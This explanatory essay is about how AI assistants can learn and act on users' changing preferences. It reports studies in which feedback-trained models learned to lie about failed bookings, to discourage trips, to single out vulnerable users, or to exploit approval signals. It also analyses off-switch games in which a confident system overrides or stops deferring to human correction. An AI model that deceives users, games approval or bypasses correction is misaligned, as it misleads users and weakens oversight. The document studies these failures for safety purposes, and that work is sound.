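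Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. Whether or not it swaps, it has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the system swaps the goals and then plays to lose.

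Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the goal on what would have happened without the system's interference. For example, a system could be told to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The system could still write its own message, but doing so would give it no information about what the people would have written. Dana's assistant would similarly serve the preferences she would have had if it had never spoken to her. It would then gain nothing by asking leading questions, but it would also ignore preferences that she formed for good reasons during a conversation. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an assistant that lets Dana correct its goals can't easily avoid the problem.

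### Are the examples contrived?

Bob has two states of mind, the system has two actions, and the scores produce the problem neatly. Carroll and colleagues reply that the examples only need to show that each objective can fail. One clear failure refutes the claim that an objective is safe in general, but it doesn't show how often a real assistant would encounter such a case.

Carroll and colleagues also defend the scores, which stand for what each version of Bob would plausibly report if asked. A defender of the real-time objective might say that if conspiracy theories really bring Bob 800 points over ten steps, the system should show them. Carroll and colleagues answer that this total adds points from two different selves, and philosophers disagree about whether such points are comparable. Another critic might say that natural Bob should have scored the first conspiracy theory far lower,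 in proportion to how long its effects would last. But then the other Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep adjusting their scores forever.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cooking game, though they didn't run it as an experiment. In the game, a person and a robot make soup. Each soup needs three deliveries of onions and one of a plate, and people come to enjoy whichever job they do more. Suppose the person starts out enjoying only plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward could gain by blocking the plates until the person switches to onions, because each soup would then give the person three enjoyable deliveries instead of one.

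They assume that the system knows all of a person's reward functions and how they change, which no real assistant does. They argue that this strengthens the conclusion, since choosing an objective remains difficult even with perfect knowledge. The assumption that a system can "do nothing" is harder to defend, because someone has to choose what counts as doing nothing, just as someone has to choose the baseline in Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence.

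### What happens when developers train for approval

Toy models can show that influencing users would earn a system more reward, but not that training would lead it to do so. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model. Another language model played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained the first model to produce more replies like those rated highly.

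In one of the four settings, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the assistant learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Both tactics target the user's state of mind, which the DR-MDP defines broadly enough to include beliefs.

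The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about success, but it learned to discourage the trip instead, which was harder to detect. Adding standard safety examples had little effect on harmful behaviour in conversations that resembled therapy, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. The examples did improve the models' results on general safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

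In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. When only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while treating the other users appropriately. Williams and colleagues accept that most people wouldn't rate replies this way, but argue from this result that a small minority is enough for a model to learn the harmful behaviour. Their argument is reasonable, but the simulation made the minority easy to identify. In the main experiment, the descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers removed those hints, but real users may not differ so consistently. Williams and colleagues did not test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems.

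A later study gave models a commercial incentive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 people chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned from the winners. In the version shown here, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content:

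| Share of messages with | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation of a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in a post | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in a post | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

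Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and disinformation in Llama's posts fell. The link between harmful content and success was also weaker than the title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches barely became more persuasive, yet misrepresentation rose by about 40%. The training did carry over to real people in one respect, as human participants preferred Llama's product descriptions from after training to the earlier ones 56% of the time.

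The best evidence from real users comes from Meta, where the effect was milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would give a message a heart. They trained language models to earn hearts while also being helpful and safe, and randomly assigned users to different versions.

| Version | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
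|---|---|---|---|
| No training for hearts | – | – | 0.7% |
| Low weight on hearts | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High weight on hearts | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is a rise from about 1.0 to 1.3 hearts per 1,000 messages. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the high weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs or preferences changed, so this is evidence that the model exploited a sign of approval, but not that it manipulated users. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, so an assistant trained this way would have fewer chances to learn what Dana values.

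## When should a system act on what it has learned, and when should it ask first?

Asking fewer questions can be reasonable, because each one takes some of Dana's time and many of the answers wouldn't change which flight she gets. Her assistant therefore needs to be able to choose a flight while still unsure of her values, and to tell when its doubt justifies a question.

### Averaging over the possibilities

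Suppose the assistant gives the student's weights a probability of 55% and the parent's weights 45%. It could pick the likelier set and ignore the other. Or it could score every flight under both sets and average the scores by probability:

expected score of x = Σ P(θ | evidence) × θ·φ(x)

| Flight | Student's weights (55%) | Parent's weights (45%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stop, $250, 7 hours | −3.70 | −3.45 | −3.59 |
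| Nonstop, $400, 4.5 hours | −4.45 | −2.45 | −3.55 |
| Nonstop to Colorado Springs, then a bus, $320, 9 hours | −4.10 | −2.50 | −3.38 |

The likelier set of weights favours the one-stop flight, but that flight has the worst average. The trip with the bus has the best average because it is tolerable under both sets, though it isn't the first choice under either. Averaging takes into account how bad each mistake would be, while acting on the likeliest estimate depends only on which mistake is less probable. Like Pettigrew's weighted average, averaging here assumes that the two sets of points are comparable.

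*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that when scores are weighted sums and each decision is separate, the best policy is to act on the average weights. Here the average weights are 0.775 points per $100, 0.95 per stop and 0.1 per hour, which put the three flights in the same order as the table.

The average weights are enough for choosing a flight, but they don't show how unsure the assistant is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a system with no way to learn more about its reward function can replace the possible reward functions with their average and behave exactly as before. Once it can ask, the spread of possible reward functions matters, because an answer may change what it does.

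### When a question is worth its cost

The value of information is the expected score of the best choice after an answer, minus the expected score of the best choice now. Suppose a correct booking is worth 100 points to Dana and a wrong one 0. Asking her would reveal which booking is correct, but it uses time and patience worth 5 points to her. If the assistant would be right with probability p without asking, booking at once scores 100p on average, and asking first scores 95. It should therefore book without asking only if it is more than 95% sure.

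If a wrong booking loses 200 points, booking at once earns 100p − 200(1 − p), which is more than 95 only when p is above 98.3%. In general, acting is better when

p > 1 − c / (G + L)

where c is the cost of the question, G the gain from a right decision and L the loss from a wrong one.

The assistant needs less confidence to act without asking when the answers it would get are unreliable. If Dana's reply points to the right booking only 90% of the time, asking and following her reply earns 90 − 5 = 85 in the first example, so the assistant should act once it is 85% sure. People in the kidney study departed from their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time, so a 10% error rate is realistic for close choices.

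The threshold falls further when mistakes are easy to correct. If Dana always notices a wrong booking and can change it for 10 points' worth of trouble, a wrong booking still earns her 90 points, so the assistant should book without asking whenever it is more than 50% sure. But if she notices only half of the mistakes, a wrong booking earns her 45 points on average, and the threshold rises to 91%.

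Irreversible decisions are the opposite case. With a possible loss of 10,000 points, the confidence threshold is 99.95%, which a few dozen remarks can't support. One answer may not be enough either. If the system is 95% confident and gets a confirming answer of a kind that is right nine times in ten, its confidence rises only to 99.4%. For something like selling Dana's house, it makes sense to ask again on another day and in different words, since two answers given in the same mood may share the same mistake.

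Confidence also declines with time. Suppose the assistant was 99% sure of what Dana wanted when it last asked, and there is a 1% chance each month that she changes her mind. After five months it should be 94% sure, which is not enough for the booking with the 95% threshold. For the booking that could lose 200 points, its confidence is too low after just one month. How long an assistant can rely on an old answer therefore depends on the decision as well as on how likely the preference is to change.

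### Estimating the value of a question in conversation

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to supply the point values and short list of possible weights that real requests lack. Its system, REVOIR, writes several guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's answer under different guesses, revises the weights, and estimates how good its next action would be. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the user's effort in reading and answering the question, is better than the expected result of acting now. If the user can correct a mistake afterwards, the estimate for acting now includes the value of what the system would learn from the correction.

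The researchers first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. A version that chose questions by information gain was almost equally accurate but asked more questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the methods based on reducing uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. When the simulated user could also correct wrong answers, only REVOIR, among the methods tested on a small Llama model, needed fewer questions and corrections in total. The other methods kept asking about things that a correction would have settled.

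In a second test, the system planned meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. All the methods used the same Llama model.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| Model trained to ask clarifying questions | 44% |
| REVOIR, new users, no examples | 49.5% |
| REVOIR, new users, with examples of other users' preferences | 56.0% |

REVOIR with examples asked about a fifth as many questions as the trained model and scored about 6 points higher on preference satisfaction than a system that always asked. The satisfaction score doesn't penalize questions, so asking fewer of them can't explain the 6 points. Without examples, REVOIR only matched the system that always asked, but it asked about one eleventh as many questions. So the evidence that REVOIR reduces questions is stronger than the evidence that it learns preferences better.

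REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when combined with another. For example, learning that the baby is coming may not change the booking until Dana also says whether her husband is coming to help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested the system with real users.

### Ask, relax or act

A question has no value if the same action is best whatever the answer. If one flight is both the cheapest and the shortest, the assistant doesn't need to know whether Dana cares more about money or time. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built a benchmark on this idea, which they published in October. The correct response depends on the set of actions that are acceptable under every preference the person might have:

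shared actions = the intersection, over all possible preferences p, of the actions acceptable under p

If at least one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have, the model should act. If each possible preference allows some action but no action fits them all, it should ask. If the request is impossible, such as a nonstop flight under $200 when none exists, asking about preferences won't help, so the model should suggest the change to the requirements that the user would mind least.

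The benchmark has 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and pairing people. The tasks come in matched pairs with the same kind of gap or restriction, but only one task in each pair needs a question or a changed requirement. Exact solvers supplied the correct responses, so the scores don't depend on another model's judgement.

GPT-6 Astra chose the right type of response 92.6% of the time and got both tasks right in 85.6% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should simply have acted. These made up half of all tasks, so it intervened needlessly in 14% of them and missed a necessary intervention in less than 1% of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 also made most of its errors (468 of 551) on tasks where it should have acted.

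Part of the problem was that the models didn't work through the alternatives. On half of the tasks, the researchers compared the original prompt with two more explicit ones. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% when the prompt specified exactly what each type of response had to contain, and to 97.6% when it also required the model to show its evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. Before asking Dana anything, her assistant could likewise pick a flight for each answer she might give.

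Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the opposite fault in ordinary reasoning models, which asked very little and mostly asked even less when they had more room to reason. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the October benchmark listed asking among the allowed responses and didn't penalize it. Together they suggest that how readily a model asks depends heavily on the set-up, so a developer can't correct it with a general instruction to ask more or less.

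Under the October rule, the assistant acts only when no answer could improve the choice, so acting is safe. But it asks too often, because the rule doesn't account for how likely or how serious a mistake would be. It would interrupt Dana even if her answer could save her only two dollars.

### The off-switch game

The same reasoning applies when the person interrupts the system. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human. It has a plan but doesn't know exactly how much the plan is worth to the human. This value is U, and switching off has a value of 0. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it continue or switch it off.

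A human who always recognises a bad plan will stop the robot exactly when U is negative. The expected values are then

acting at once: E[U]

switching off: 0

waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting for the person to decide is never worse than carrying out the plan or switching itself off, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The gain is the value of information, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good. A robot that is unsure of the person's values therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even if nobody instructs it to.

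The reason to ask first weakens as the robot becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the human makes mistakes. Suppose Dana's assistant wants to swap her hotel reservation for a cheaper one that she can't cancel. She gains 50 points if the swap suits her and loses 100 if it doesn't. In the last column, she decides wrongly about the swap 5% of the time.

| Probability that the swap suits her | Swap now | Wait, if Dana never errs | Wait, if Dana errs 5% of the time |
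|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 40 | 37 |
| 99% | 48.5 | 49.5 | 47 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 47.5 |

When the assistant is 80% confident, it should clearly let her decide, but at 99%, even her small error rate makes bypassing her the better choice. That is sometimes the right result, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the calculation uses the system's own confidence, and a system that is confidently wrong will treat a justified objection as the person's mistake. The researchers warn designers that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one won't be of much use.

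Milli and colleagues showed in simulations how this could happen. Their robot learned a person's values from orders and obeyed less as it learned, because it could increasingly tell which orders were mistakes. This worked well when its model included everything the person cared about. When the model left out some features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Similarly, if Dana's user model has no entry for strollers, the system would mistake her request for a longer connection for an error. Adding irrelevant features to the robot's model did less harm because it made the robot more obedient.

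They also propose checking the robot's model during a trial period, in which the robot follows every order while a program counts how often the model can account for the person's first order. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the argument depends on a correct model. If programmers make an error in the reward function or the starting probabilities, the system can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command, even though shutdown commands exist to handle such errors. Carey would prefer a safeguard that depends on one small, verified component. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a system might not value learning, or might not be certain that deferring would teach it our actual preferences.

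Later versions of the game relax its assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone may not be enough. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. If the assistant has read about an airline strike and Dana hasn't, it can infer less about her values from her refusal to change flights. It should tell her about the strike before it treats her refusal as informed.

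The problem is worse if the assistant assumes that values never change. After 40 cheap bookings, it is almost certain of Dana's values and has almost no reason to listen when she objects, even though she may be objecting because her values have changed. An assistant that allows for a 1 in 50 chance of change before each booking can never be more than 98% sure that her values haven't changed, so it always has some reason to defer to her. Even so, her power to cancel a booking shouldn't depend on this calculation. Developers can make the cancel button work whatever the user model contains.

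### How well can a system predict someone's answers?

Asking Dana might seem pointless if an assistant could predict the answer well enough. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a language model can predict people's answers. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, talking about their life stories and views. The participants then completed surveys and played economic games for real money, and did both again two weeks later. A language model received each person's interview transcript and tried to answer as that person would.

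The table shows how often each method matched people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The figures come from the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5.

| Source of the prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
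| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains was a ratio: the simulations were 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. By the same method, the new result for interviews is 87% (69.4 ÷ 79.5). The ratio looks high partly because many questions have a popular answer, and always guessing that answer would give a ratio of 75%. The interview closes half of the gap between this baseline and the person's own consistency, and the interview and survey together close two thirds.

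The newer result uses the same participants, so it confirms the finding with another model but not with another group of people. A smaller open model reached 69.0% accuracy with the interviews and surveys, and 75.2% after training on other participants' answers to the same questions. Much of the interview was unnecessary, since accuracy was 68.7% with a bullet-point summary in place of the transcript and 67.1% with a random fifth of it.

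The interviews did not improve predictions of people's choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey added, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is involved. Dana's bookings involve money, so a system that predicts her opinions well may not predict her purchases well.

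These averages are well below the 95% needed to book without asking in the earlier example. A system could still be 99% sure of some answers and 50% sure of others, so it needs a reliable confidence estimate for each question.

### Predicting for patients who can't answer

Predicting what a person would want is most tempting when nobody can ask them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman with severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to continue artificial feeding. In many places, relatives are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Earp and colleagues report that relatives are only slightly better than chance at identifying that choice when the medically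 best treatment is unclear.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use surveys to estimate what people of the same age, sex and background usually want. Critics replied that such an estimate leaves out the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, the P4, which would use a language model trained on material from the patient, such as emails, medical records, questionnaires and past treatment decisions. It would also predict "process preferences", which concern how others should make the decision. For example, a patient might want her husband to decide, even if a computer could guess her wishes more accurately.

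The proposal drew sixteen published responses in two journals. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends the proposal against these and later critics. Some critics doubt that language models are accurate enough, or worry that small changes in a prompt could change a life-or-death prediction. Others object that a model can't understand a patient's reasons as someone who knows the patient can, or fear for privacy and the family's role. Earp and colleagues accept that the technical doubts must be tested by experiment. They think whether a model can understand reasons depends on what "understand" means.

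Two of the critics, Starke and Jox, have since helped build a related prototype. Its accuracy reached 70.6%, which its developers describe as equal to or better than typical estimates for human relatives. This suggests that relatives usually do much better than chance, so the earlier description seems to fit only harder cases. Earp and colleagues also describe Park's original result as an accuracy of about 85%, approaching people's own consistency. But the 85% was accuracy relative to that consistency, so the result supports the P4 less than it seems to.

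Testing a P4 on the patients who need it is nearly impossible because they can't confirm its predictions, and those who recover may have changed in the meantime. Researchers can ask healthy people about hypothetical illnesses and compare their answers with the predictions, but people often misjudge how they would feel in circumstances they haven't experienced.

More accurate predictions of what a patient would have decided would not settle whether that decision should determine the treatment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates these two questions, and Dresser would dispute that it should for patients like Margo. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the P4 and proposes a different AI tool, and *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues for tools that help people make choices instead of inferring their preferences.

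Earp and colleagues welcome one suggestion that comes close to meeting that last demand. To save the person effort, the predictor could draft an advance directive while they are still well. The person could then correct and approve the draft, and its authority would come from that approval.

A prediction can't replace consent when the person can still answer. If Dana's assistant cancels her gym membership without asking, she may reasonably mind, even if she would probably have agreed. She can give permission in advance for a class of decisions, for example by letting the assistant choose any seat and any fare under $300. Her user model should therefore record which decisions she wants to make herself, as well as what she would probably choose.

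### Letting people correct the model

Approval is meaningful only if people can see what they are approving. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) translates the numbers in a preference model into statements that a user can edit.

Their method prompts a language model with many pairs of options to get reasons someone might choose each one. It condenses these reasons into about ten named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" and "action intensity" for films, and finds a direction in the preference model's numbers that corresponds to each name. After a person makes a choice, the system can show what it is about to infer, for instance that the person loves emotional films, and the person can correct it right away.

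The researchers tested this in July 2026 with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only made these choices. After each choice, a second group also marked each of three inferences to keep or remove, and a third could change each inference on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, compared with random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
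| Adding keep-or-remove feedback | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding five-step feedback | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The figures show the change in how accurately the model predicted choices it hadn't seen. Naming the dimensions helped most and required no extra work from participants. Their corrections added a smaller gain, mainly after the first few choices, when the model had little other evidence. An assistant would therefore benefit most from showing Dana its inferences when it starts on something new, such as hotels.

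For films, keep-or-remove feedback didn't improve the predictions, but participants in that group still clearly preferred the profile that included their feedback. People may like a profile because they helped to write it, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that it is accurate. The same caution applies to participants' high approval of CLIPR's rules.

Editing a profile requires Dana to look at it. Three other safeguards require less of her attention, and they catch different mistakes:

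| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before a new entry takes effect | A misunderstanding, before it does any harm | Later changes, and errors that she approves without reading closely |
| An expiry date on each entry | A preference that has changed without any remark | A fresh mistake, or an entry that is wrong but not yet due for review |
| A record linking each remark to the decisions it influenced | An accurate entry that the assistant applied in the wrong place | Harm that nobody notices, or that can't be undone |

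Confirmation requires a question every time, so it suits entries that could affect expensive or permanent decisions. An expiry date requires no question until it arrives, and then the assistant should ask about the entry rather than delete it. Otherwise it would forget things that Dana rarely mentions but still cares about, such as never landing after midnight. The date should also depend on the decision. The assistant can still use a two-year-old remark about window seats to choose a seat, but it shouldn't rely on an equally old remark about medical treatment for anything without discussing it with her again.

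The record is the only one of the three that helps after something has gone wrong. If Dana asks why she is on a 6 a.m. flight, the assistant can show her that it relied on "I'll take whatever's cheapest", which she said in March about a work trip. She can then limit that remark to work trips, and the assistant can find the other bookings it based on the remark and ask whether she wants to change those too.
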